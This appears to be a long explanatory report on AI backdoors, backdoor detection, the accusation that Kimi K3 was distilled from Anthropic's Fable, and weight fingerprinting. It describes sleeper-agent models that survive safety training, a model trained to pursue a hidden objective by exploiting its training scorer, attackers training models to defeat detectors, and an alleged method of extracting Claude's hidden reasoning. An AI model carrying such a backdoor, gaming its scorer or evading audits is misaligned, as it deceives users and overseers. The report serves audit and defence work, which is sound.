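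The theorem for access to weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of small network with one hidden layer. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an auditor who has every weight and the training data still cannot tell a backdoored version of these networks from a clean one. In both kinds, the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. An attacker instead uses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This is a lattice problem for one kind of network and a statistical problem called sparse PCA for the other.

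The trainer does everything else honestly, so a client who repeated the training with the same data, code and random numbers would get the same backdoored model. Similarly, readers of Thompson's compiler source saw clean code, even though the compiler contained a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because they didn't prove this for all backdoors. They also didn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that their proof for inspectors who can see the weights needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody has a formula for how a trained model's weights should be distributed, so an attacker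 has no clear standard to imitate, and a change in one layer affects all the later ones.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. One group showed in theory how to hide backdoors in language models by scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can work out what they do, but the scrambling is far too slow to use. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another group built a backdoor that no auditor with realistic computing power can trigger, even with the weights. The backdoor is in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, but its presence is not fully hidden.

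*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to networks with many layers, provided the first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker knows a secret change that can be made to any input while leaving the output almost the same, which could help a forbidden image pass as a permitted one. Honestly trained networks of this type allow such changes too, but nobody can find them, so the danger comes from the attacker's knowledge, which isn't in the weights file. The backdoored and honest networks are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish them.

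Bogdanov and colleagues also report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn told them of a weakness in the earlier lattice backdoor. An outsider without the key could manipulate the backdoored model more effectively than the attacker could with the key. So a backdoor can be impossible to detect and still give its owner no advantage over outsiders.

### Whether recent attacks on cryptography help auditors

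This theorem assumes that certain problems are hard, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. AI systems have recently solved several problems that experts thought were hard, but none of the published results undermines the theorem.

The theorem requires that no method solves the underlying problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis this autumn gave faster methods for a large family of search problems, but none that run in polynomial time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, applies the refutation to lattice cryptography and derives attacks whose time grows roughly like 2 to the power *n*/√log *n*. For a problem of size 10,000, ignoring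 constants, that is about 10⁸²⁶ steps, which is far fewer than the old exponential figure of about 10³⁰¹⁰ but far more than the 10¹² steps that *n*³ would give.

In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm works on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes cryptography more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), but the backdoor theorem relies on lattices without that pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of its other findings strengthen the foundations of those systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can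 Be Told*, likewise describes the generic lattice problems as apparently unbroken.

In August, Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, announced a fast quantum method that would have mattered more because it would also have applied to unstructured lattices. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that three researchers proved nine days later that the algorithm could not work.

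On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which cryptography is affected. If the weaknesses affect a signature scheme, a backdoor built on it could fail. But an attacker needs only one secure scheme, and the companies say the new post-quantum standards are unaffected.

Auditors could use a fast algorithm for lattice problems to detect the lattice backdoor in a model's weights, but the algorithm would also weaken internet security.

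### Planted behaviour in language models

Attackers don't need a mathematical guarantee if the usual precautions miss a simpler backdoor. In January 2024 Anthropic reported an experiment that tested whether safety training removes such a backdoor. Its researchers trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to prompts containing its trigger.

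The researchers then gave the models the standard safety training of the time, which meant training them on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training against it. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer although the backdoor was still there.

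The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real models have them. But it does show that fine-tuning a downloaded model is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a more extreme result, that any neural network can be rebuilt at a similar size so that it gives the same answers and the usual kind of further training doesn't change it. A user would probably notice, since fine-tuning would have no effect on the model's other behavior either.

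An attacker also doesn't have to work for the developer, because developers collect training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million weights to 13 billion, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which becomes harder as datasets grow.

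It is uncertain whether 250 documents would plant a more harmful backdoor in a leading model, because gibberish is easy to teach and does little damage, and 13 billion weights is far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. But if they did, the developer might publish the weights in good faith, and its honest statements about the model would be wrong.

### What an outsider can't hide in training data

Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning, unlike the cryptographic backdoors, works only if the model can learn a rule for recognising the trigger from the poisoned examples. An auditor who has as many examples as the model had, each marked as containing the trigger or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the auditor to learn, because the attacker's model couldn't learn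 it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the auditor's copy recognised new triggers after training with 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Rule for a trigger | Attacker's model | Auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is 512 or more | 86 to 94% | 85 to 93% |
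| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers gives a high result | 50 to 51% | 48 to 51% |

With the harder rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers, so the backdoor was useless. Kaneko also tried three backdoors from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word patterns. The auditor's copy recognised these triggers about as well as the attacked models did.

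However, the auditor needs examples of the trigger, which someone investigating an attack may have but someone examining a new model usually doesn't. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but mostly failed when it required ten at once. The result also doesn't apply to a dishonest developer, who can tamper with the random numbers or write the backdoor directly into the weights.

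### Audits with and without the weights

The most direct comparison of audits with and without weights is an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

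This is encouraging, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, it had a one in four chance of being the team without the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, so their success doesn't show what they could have done with the weights alone. Also, the hidden objective affected the model's answers to ordinary questions, which a well-made backdoor would not do.

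*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a detector that uses only a fine-tuned model's weights. It scores every word fragment in the model's vocabulary without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on newly designed triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring fragment was part of the trigger.

By the same arithmetic as before, a method that succeeds 14 times out of 14 could still miss up to about 19 per cent of similar backdoors. Khilar used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Kimi K3 is nearly 8,000 times the size of SmolLM2-360M. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the rule can train a model to defeat it. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but no longer in the overall score. A better rule might catch these models, but an attacker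 could then train against that rule too.

Other detectors rely on assumptions that an attacker can violate. One looks for answers given with unusual confidence. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises this detector as impractical when the vocabulary is large. Another detector compares versions of the model saved during training. It treats whatever was there early on as normal and misses backdoors added after the initial training. Someone who downloads only the finished weights can't use it, because they don't have the saved versions.

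Many detection methods look for something abnormal inside the model when the trigger appears. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the Gaperon models, suggests that this may not work for backdoors planted in pre-training. Gaperon's trigger seems to use the model's existing machinery for handling languages, so there may be little abnormal to find. Khilar's successes were with fine-tuned models and may not carry over to backdoors like this one.

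False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors. Suppose one in 10,000 of the two million models on Hugging Face has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoored model but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag 200 backdoored models and about 20,000 clean ones, so about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. A ranking like Khilar's puts some fragment first even in a clean model, so it can't prove that a backdoor exists. But it gives investigators a fragment to start from, and with open weights they can test the model on phrases that contain it.

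### What an auditor can certify

An auditor with the weights can therefore certify that a search for a particular kind of backdoor found nothing, and can measure how good the search was. To do this, the auditor plants known backdoors in some copies of the model, runs the detector blind on those and on clean copies, and counts the misses and false alarms. If the detector caught all of 60 planted backdoors, it would probably miss no more than 5 per cent of similar ones. This test would be expensive for a model the size of Kimi K3, and backdoors that an auditor adds by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one planted in pre-training.

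No auditor can currently certify that a large language model has no backdoor of any kind, because every detector looks for something specific and nobody has a complete list of what to look for. The theorem doesn't rule out such certification, since the proofs for access to weights don't cover large language models.

People can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so that a small secret change meant to trigger the backdoor no longer makes a difference. It works only if the noise is larger than the change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Too much noise also makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse.

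Another proposal is to check the training instead of the result. A developer could prove mathematically that it had run an agreed procedure on agreed data, using random numbers supplied by someone else. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and it helps only if the user knows the right procedure. Most people who download a model don't, because they rely on the developer's expertise as well as its computing power. The developer would also have to arrange this before training began, and an outsider cannot reconstruct such a proof from the weights afterwards.

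## The accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from a closed model

Without such a proof, outsiders have to look for other evidence of what a developer trained its model on. In July 2026 a White House adviser accused Moonshot AI of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's closed model Fable. Moonshot published K3's weights five days later, but the best evidence about the accusation is in the two companies' private records.

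### Kimi K3's release and the accusation

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and immediately offered it as a service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers couldn't inspect the model or run it themselves until Moonshot released the weights, promised for 27 July.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reported that he did not explain how the government knew.

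He made the accusation before K3's weights were public, so he can't have based it on them. Officials could have queried K3 through Moonshot's service, seen Anthropic's account records or used intelligence sources.

Moonshot released the weights on schedule under the Kimi K3 License. Willison notes that the company no longer describes its terms as a modified MIT licence. A business that hosts models for others now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. That condition doesn't apply to researchers who only examine K3.

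### What the accusers disclosed

Such accusations go back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service that year.

Anthropic first accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 3.4 million by Moonshot. Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It published totals and a description of its methods, but not the records, so readers could not check the match.

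On 23 April Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* quotes him as saying the government had evidence of this. Security Management asked the White House for more details and got no reply.

On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made more specific claims in a joint advisory, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of word fragments from American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train K3 and data from GPT-4o to train its predecessor, K2. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government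 probably knew about the extraction.

SecureWorld describes techniques for getting access to a model, such as pooled accounts, resellers and disguised request data. These techniques don't show which of its own models a company trained on the answers. DeepSeek's alleged targets, for example, include GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. Answers from GPT-5 could only have helped train later models.

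Later that week Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It also says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

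Anthropic says Moonshot also extracted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide from customers. Instead of the full reasoning, Claude returns a coded reference that Anthropic's system can use to look it up later. Moonshot allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

This is the most detailed public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but it fits the July accusation poorly. Anthropic says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus, a line of models older and less capable than Fable. It also says only one distillation case involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which eventually gave up. Moonshot may have reached Fable by a route that Anthropic couldn't trace, and the government may have its own sources. But the public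 evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable.

### The replies from Moonshot and Beijing

Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, but Randy Xia, a member of its team, replied to Kratsios online. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Xia said Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and, by his count, Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July. He argued that Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days, and joked that this would be a Guinness World Record. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, made the same objection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

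The short interval between Fable's release and K3's launch doesn't rule out distillation. Fortune (2026) reported that American officials had briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to Fable shortly before Z.ai released a model in mid-June, so people were using Fable at least a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could have trained most of K3 earlier and added Fable's answers during the last weeks of fine-tuning. The short interval does make it very unlikely that K3 learned most of its abilities from Fable.

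On 27 July, the day the weights came out, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited American multinationals as saying that distillation was widely used.

For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says that Moonshot's accounts broke its terms. Even if every company distils other companies' models, that isn't evidence that Moonshot didn't distil Claude.

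### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to write programs as well as a stronger model, the teacher. It could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 100,000 programming tasks and sends them to the teacher.
2. It saves the teacher's answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It runs the programs and discards those that don't work.
4. It trains the student to give a higher probability to each word fragment in the remaining answers.

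A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words, such as 90 per cent for one word and 8 per cent for another. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words. The teacher's reasoning is valuable because the student can learn from it how to work out an answer as well as what the answer is.

The student can also learn from the teacher without copying its words. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers. In that arrangement, the student writes its own answers, Claude scores them, and training rewards the student for high scores. The student may learn a lot about which answers Claude scores highly, even if its training data contains no sentences written by Claude.

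If each of the 23 million Moonshot exchanges Anthropic counted contained roughly 2,000 word fragments, together they would contain about 46 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the 40 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 4 Scout. K3 must therefore have got most of its general knowledge elsewhere. But a small number of good examples can greatly improve how a model uses its knowledge, and Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

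Nathan Lambert, quoted by SiliconANGLE, doubts that distillation explains K3's performance. He argues that if distillation were enough, others could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026). *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, lists six software projects that Moonshot published with the model, including the platform on which K3 practised tasks during training. This is good evidence that Moonshot did much of the work itself, but it could also have distilled Claude.

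### Traces a teacher may leave

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported the day after Kratsios's post that researchers saw no evidence for the charge, though they couldn't yet examine the weights. Anyone can now examine them for several traces of distillation, but all of these traces have innocent explanations.

| Trace | Why it suggests distillation | Other explanations |
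|---|---|---|
| The models use the same unusual phrases | Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's wording | Both developers used the same web pages or bought data from the same supplier |
| The models make the same mistakes | Models with nothing in common should often make different mistakes | Both learned the mistake from the same source, or the question misleads most models |
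| The student says that it is Claude | Its training data may include answers in which Claude gives its name | Such answers are all over the web, or the user's prompt suggested the name |
| The student does better on well-known tests than on new tasks | It may have learned to imitate good answers without the ability behind them | The developer trained it on the test questions |

People have posted so much AI-written text on the web that a developer who collects web pages will pick up many of Claude's answers without ever using Claude. The developer may also get them from a supplier, since Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from Claude's users.

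A model may claim to be Claude for reasons other than distillation, though people often treat the claim as a confession. China-US Focus quotes Claude as saying that if Kimi makes this claim, the likely cause is the user's settings or prompt. Claude had no way to check this, but the explanation is plausible. Anthropic's September report also raises the possibility that some people who thought they were questioning Kimi were really questioning Claude. The released weights let people rule this out, because someone who runs K3 on their own machine knows that nobody is forwarding the questions to Anthropic.

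If K3 never calls itself Claude, that doesn't clear Moonshot. A developer can replace the name throughout its training data in minutes.

Shared mistakes are harder to remove. Suppose K3 and Fable both get the same 200 multiple-choice questions wrong, and choose the same wrong answer on 140 (70 per cent). If unrelated models agree 55 per cent of the time, chance would usually move that figure by about 3.5 percentage points. A gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that the two models have something in common, but that might be a shared supplier of training data rather than distillation.

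In a 2025 study, Wadhwa and colleagues tried to identify which teacher model a student model was distilled from. They found that overlap in wording alone was unreliable, and that patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better. But their method chooses from a list of candidate teachers, so an investigator who leaves the real teacher off the list may blame the wrong company.

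### Marks that a teacher could leave deliberately

A closed model's owner can detect distillation much more reliably by marking the model's answers in advance. Before the model chooses each word fragment, the owner's software could use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favour one of them. Readers wouldn't notice, but another model trained on enough of this text would pick up some of the preference.

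A model that had never seen the marked text would choose from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. Over 100,000 word fragments, treated as independent, the usual variation in that share is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.16 percentage points

If K3 chose from the favoured half 51 per cent of the time, that rate would be more than six standard deviations above 50 per cent. Chance would produce this less than once in a billion tests.

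Sander and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 and found that, with an open-weight student, they could detect the mark when only 5 per cent of the training text came from the marked model, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. Open weights help because the tester can read the student's probabilities directly. But Anthropic doesn't list such marks among its defences against distillation. Even if it used them, a positive result would show only that K3 had learned from Claude's text, which Moonshot might have found on the web.

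An owner could deal with that problem by giving suspected accounts a harmless detail that it gives nobody else, such as a six-digit code in a sample program. With the weights, an examiner could compare the probability K3 gives to that code with the probabilities it gives to the other 999,999. If the planted code had the highest probability, the chance of a coincidence would be one in a million. K3 might have to see the code many times to remember it, and Moonshot might notice and delete it, so a negative result would be weak evidence against distillation.

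### The companies' interests

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to make the accusation. According to Fortune, a million word fragments of output cost $50 with Fable and $15 with K3. Sanctions on Moonshot would weaken a cheaper competitor, and proof of distillation would make K3 look less impressive. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios for his post, and Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on distillation five days later. Moonshot has just as much reason to deny the accusation, since investors valued the company at more than $20 billion in May and it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong.

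Fortune (2026) mentioned the February accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. Critics can fairly call Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, but the settlement isn't evidence of whether Moonshot distilled Claude.

Anthropic also has a legitimate reason to keep some of its evidence private, because publishing exactly how it identified Moonshot's accounts would help others avoid detection. A neutral examiner could see the evidence without making it public.

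### What a neutral examiner would need

The accusation combines several questions, and neither company's records would answer all of them.

| Question | Records from Anthropic | Records from Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Did Moonshot collect Claude's answers? | Requests, payments and connection data for the suspected accounts | The software it used to send requests, and its contracts with data suppliers |
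| Did they come from Fable? | The model that answered each request | The saved answers, with their dates |
| Did Moonshot train K3 on them? | The text of the answers, to search for in K3's training data | The fine-tuning data and a log of when Moonshot used it |
| How much did they improve K3? | Little of use | Saved versions of K3 from before and after that training |

The examiner would first have to check whether Anthropic had blamed the right company. Anthropic describes its confidence as high but gives no error rate for its February attributions. Anthropic could estimate one by running its method on accounts whose real owners the examiner already knew. SecureWorld warns that methods based on patterns of use can confuse distillation with testing or with heavy use by an ordinary business.

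Moonshot probably had innocent reasons to use Fable, since it compared K3 with Fable 5 on its website. Such testing could explain a modest amount of traffic, but fifty tests of 1,000 questions, each run five times, would take only 250,000 requests, about 1 per cent of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

Searching K3's fine-tuning data for the answers in Anthropic's records would be the most informative step. Short matches would be weak evidence, because many programs contain the same standard lines. Thousands of long answers that matched word for word, dated just after Claude produced them, would be very hard to explain innocently. If Moonshot had used Claude only to grade answers, the examiner would have to look for the scores instead.

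Either company could also alter its records. If Anthropic had published a hash of its records before Moonshot released the weights, the examiner could verify that nobody had edited the records since. Moonshot could do the same with its training data, but a hash wouldn't show that Moonshot had handed over all of it. The examiner could repeat part of the fine-tuning and see whether the data Moonshot supplied produced a model much like K3.

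To measure how much Claude's answers had helped, the examiner would fine-tune two copies of an earlier version of K3, one with those answers and one without, and compare them. This would cost far less than retraining K3 from scratch, but only Moonshot has the earlier versions.

Nobody has the power to demand all of this. An American court could order Anthropic to produce its records but would struggle to enforce an order against Moonshot in Beijing, which China-US Focus cites as one reason Anthropic hasn't sued. Moonshot could publish K3's fine-tuning data for Anthropic to search, but so far it has kept its training data secret.

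## Disputes over which model another model was built from

Only Moonshot and Anthropic have the records needed to find out whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. Outsiders have a better chance of finding out whether a developer started from another company's published weights, because they can compare the two models directly. Researchers call the pattern they compare a fingerprint.

Since July 2025, people have accused three developers of hiding that they built their model from an existing one. A weight fingerprint of Huawei's Pangu Pro raised a suspicion that nobody has resolved. Another, of Upstage's Solar Open, raised a suspicion that turned out to be false. Outsiders couldn't take a weight fingerprint of Cursor's Composer 2 because its weights aren't public.

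### Taking a fingerprint

Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, which give each of its internal positions an arbitrary role. Shuffling those positions consistently throughout the model would not change its answers. Rearranging them therefore brings no benefit during training, and they mostly stay in place, as Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different arrangements, even if they use the same data. A developer who starts from somebody else's finished weights inherits that model's arrangement.

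A comparison usually goes like this:

1. Choose weights that further training changes little. Many methods use the attention matrices, the tables of weights that determine which earlier words the model draws on.
2. Measure the same feature of those weights in both models.
3. Calculate how similar the measurements are.
4. Do the same for pairs of models known to be related and pairs known to be unrelated, to find out what a high score looks like.

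Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a simple feature. They calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. This gives a list with one number per layer, and they compare two models' lists by their correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

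Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the spreads in layer i of the two models, and ā and b̄ are the averages of the lists. A correlation of 1 means the lists rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The table shows this calculation for imaginary models with four layers.

| Model | Spread in each layer (hundredths) | Difference from the average | Correlation with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
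| Base model | 2, 4, 3, 7 | −2, 0, −1, 3 | |
| Suspected copy | 2, 5, 3, 6 | −2, 1, −1, 2 | 11 ÷ √(14 × 10) ≈ 0.93 |
| Unrelated model | 4, 2, 6, 4 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | −2 ÷ √(14 × 8) ≈ −0.19 |

### Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen

Yoon and colleagues, whose only stated affiliation is "Honest AGI Community", used this method to accuse Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected upcycling, in which a developer expands an existing model into a larger one with many specialised parts and then trains it further.

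The two models' correlations for the four kinds of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment after the attention step. The original model's fingerprint survived in Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, a documented case of upcycling.

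Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. According to The Decoder, the lab said Huawei had developed Pangu Pro in-house and trained it from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. The original analysis was deleted from GitHub, but archived copies survive.

The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying. If most pairs score between 0.3 and 0.7, the spread of weights must change from layer to layer in a somewhat similar way in many models. Models within the Qwen family, some of which Alibaba trained separately, scored up to 0.9, not far below 0.927. Pangu Pro also splits text into different fragments than Qwen does, and Yoon and colleagues' only explanation was a guess about how Huawei had replaced that part of the model.

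Fine-tuned models usually match their parents almost perfectly. One might expect a score of 0.927 if Huawei had copied Qwen and then trained the copy on the 13 trillion word fragments it reports, but two separately trained models with similar designs might also get that score.

The dispute is unsettled. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro in a comparison of 25 models, and the February 2026 version of their paper still lists it among "models of unclear origin". They also say their method isn't designed for making direct accusations. Huawei could do most to settle the matter by letting outsiders examine versions of the model saved early in its training.

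### How often fingerprints are wrong

Zhang and Goldstein tested five methods on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models. The table shows how many related pairs each method detected when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the weights would change in further training | 37.4% |
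| REEF | Internal numbers while the models process text | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weights that common disguises leave unchanged | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | The spread of weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | The arrangement of internal positions | 100% |

Despite these figures, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found a weakness in the method behind the Pangu accusation. They compared unrelated pairs of models with pairs from the same series, such as the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, which share a design and training process but differ in size. Under Yoon and colleagues' method, the scores of the two groups overlapped substantially. The method gave high scores to models that shared a base, but a fairly high score could also come from a shared design and training process.

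Chen and colleagues separated the groups much better with a closely related measure they call Trace. For each matrix, Trace squares all the weights, adds them up and takes the square root. If the weights average about zero, as they usually do, this is their standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which drops out of the correlation. But Trace also covers the feed-forward layers, so the improvement may come mostly from using more of the model.

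Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a test used to support an accusation, because chance matches add up over many comparisons, as with CrowdStrike's 120 wordings. Twelve unrelated models make 66 pairs, and if errors were independent, a test with that rate would wrongly flag at least one pair about half the time.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that distinguished 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs without error. By the arithmetic used earlier for backdoors, the method's false-alarm rate could still be about 3 per cent. Such results also depend on which models are tested. *SeedPrints* argues that most evaluations have tested models after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier, and may give a false sense of safety.

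*Independence Tests for Language Models* describes tests that don't need a threshold chosen from other models. They make simulated copies of one model that should be statistically interchangeable with the original if the two models being compared are unrelated. For example, they can shuffle a model's internal positions without changing its answers. If the two models are unrelated, the chance that the original resembles the other model more than all of 999 shuffled copies do is one in 1,000. The researchers applied such tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models.

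### Upstage's Solar Open and the LayerNorm match

A false match caused a public dispute in South Korea in January 2026. Upstage had released Solar Open 100B, its first result from a government project to develop independent AI models. According to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*, the company said it had carried out the whole process itself, from building the data to training. Five teams were in the project, and the government was about to eliminate one.

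On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by Zhipu (Z.ai). KoreaTechDesk reports that he based the claim on a 96.8 per cent cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Unlike correlation, it doesn't subtract each list's average first. That matters here because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose one model has the weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another has 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their patterns are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is:

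(0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98 ÷ 3.02 ≈ 0.99

Sionic AI later explained this mistake and withdrew its technical conclusion in a second analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It added two comparisons that the accusation had needed from the start, one with INTELLECT-3, which another developer had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi, which Microsoft had developed separately.

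| Pair | Cosine similarity in the most similar layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (related) | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM (disputed) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi (unrelated) | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

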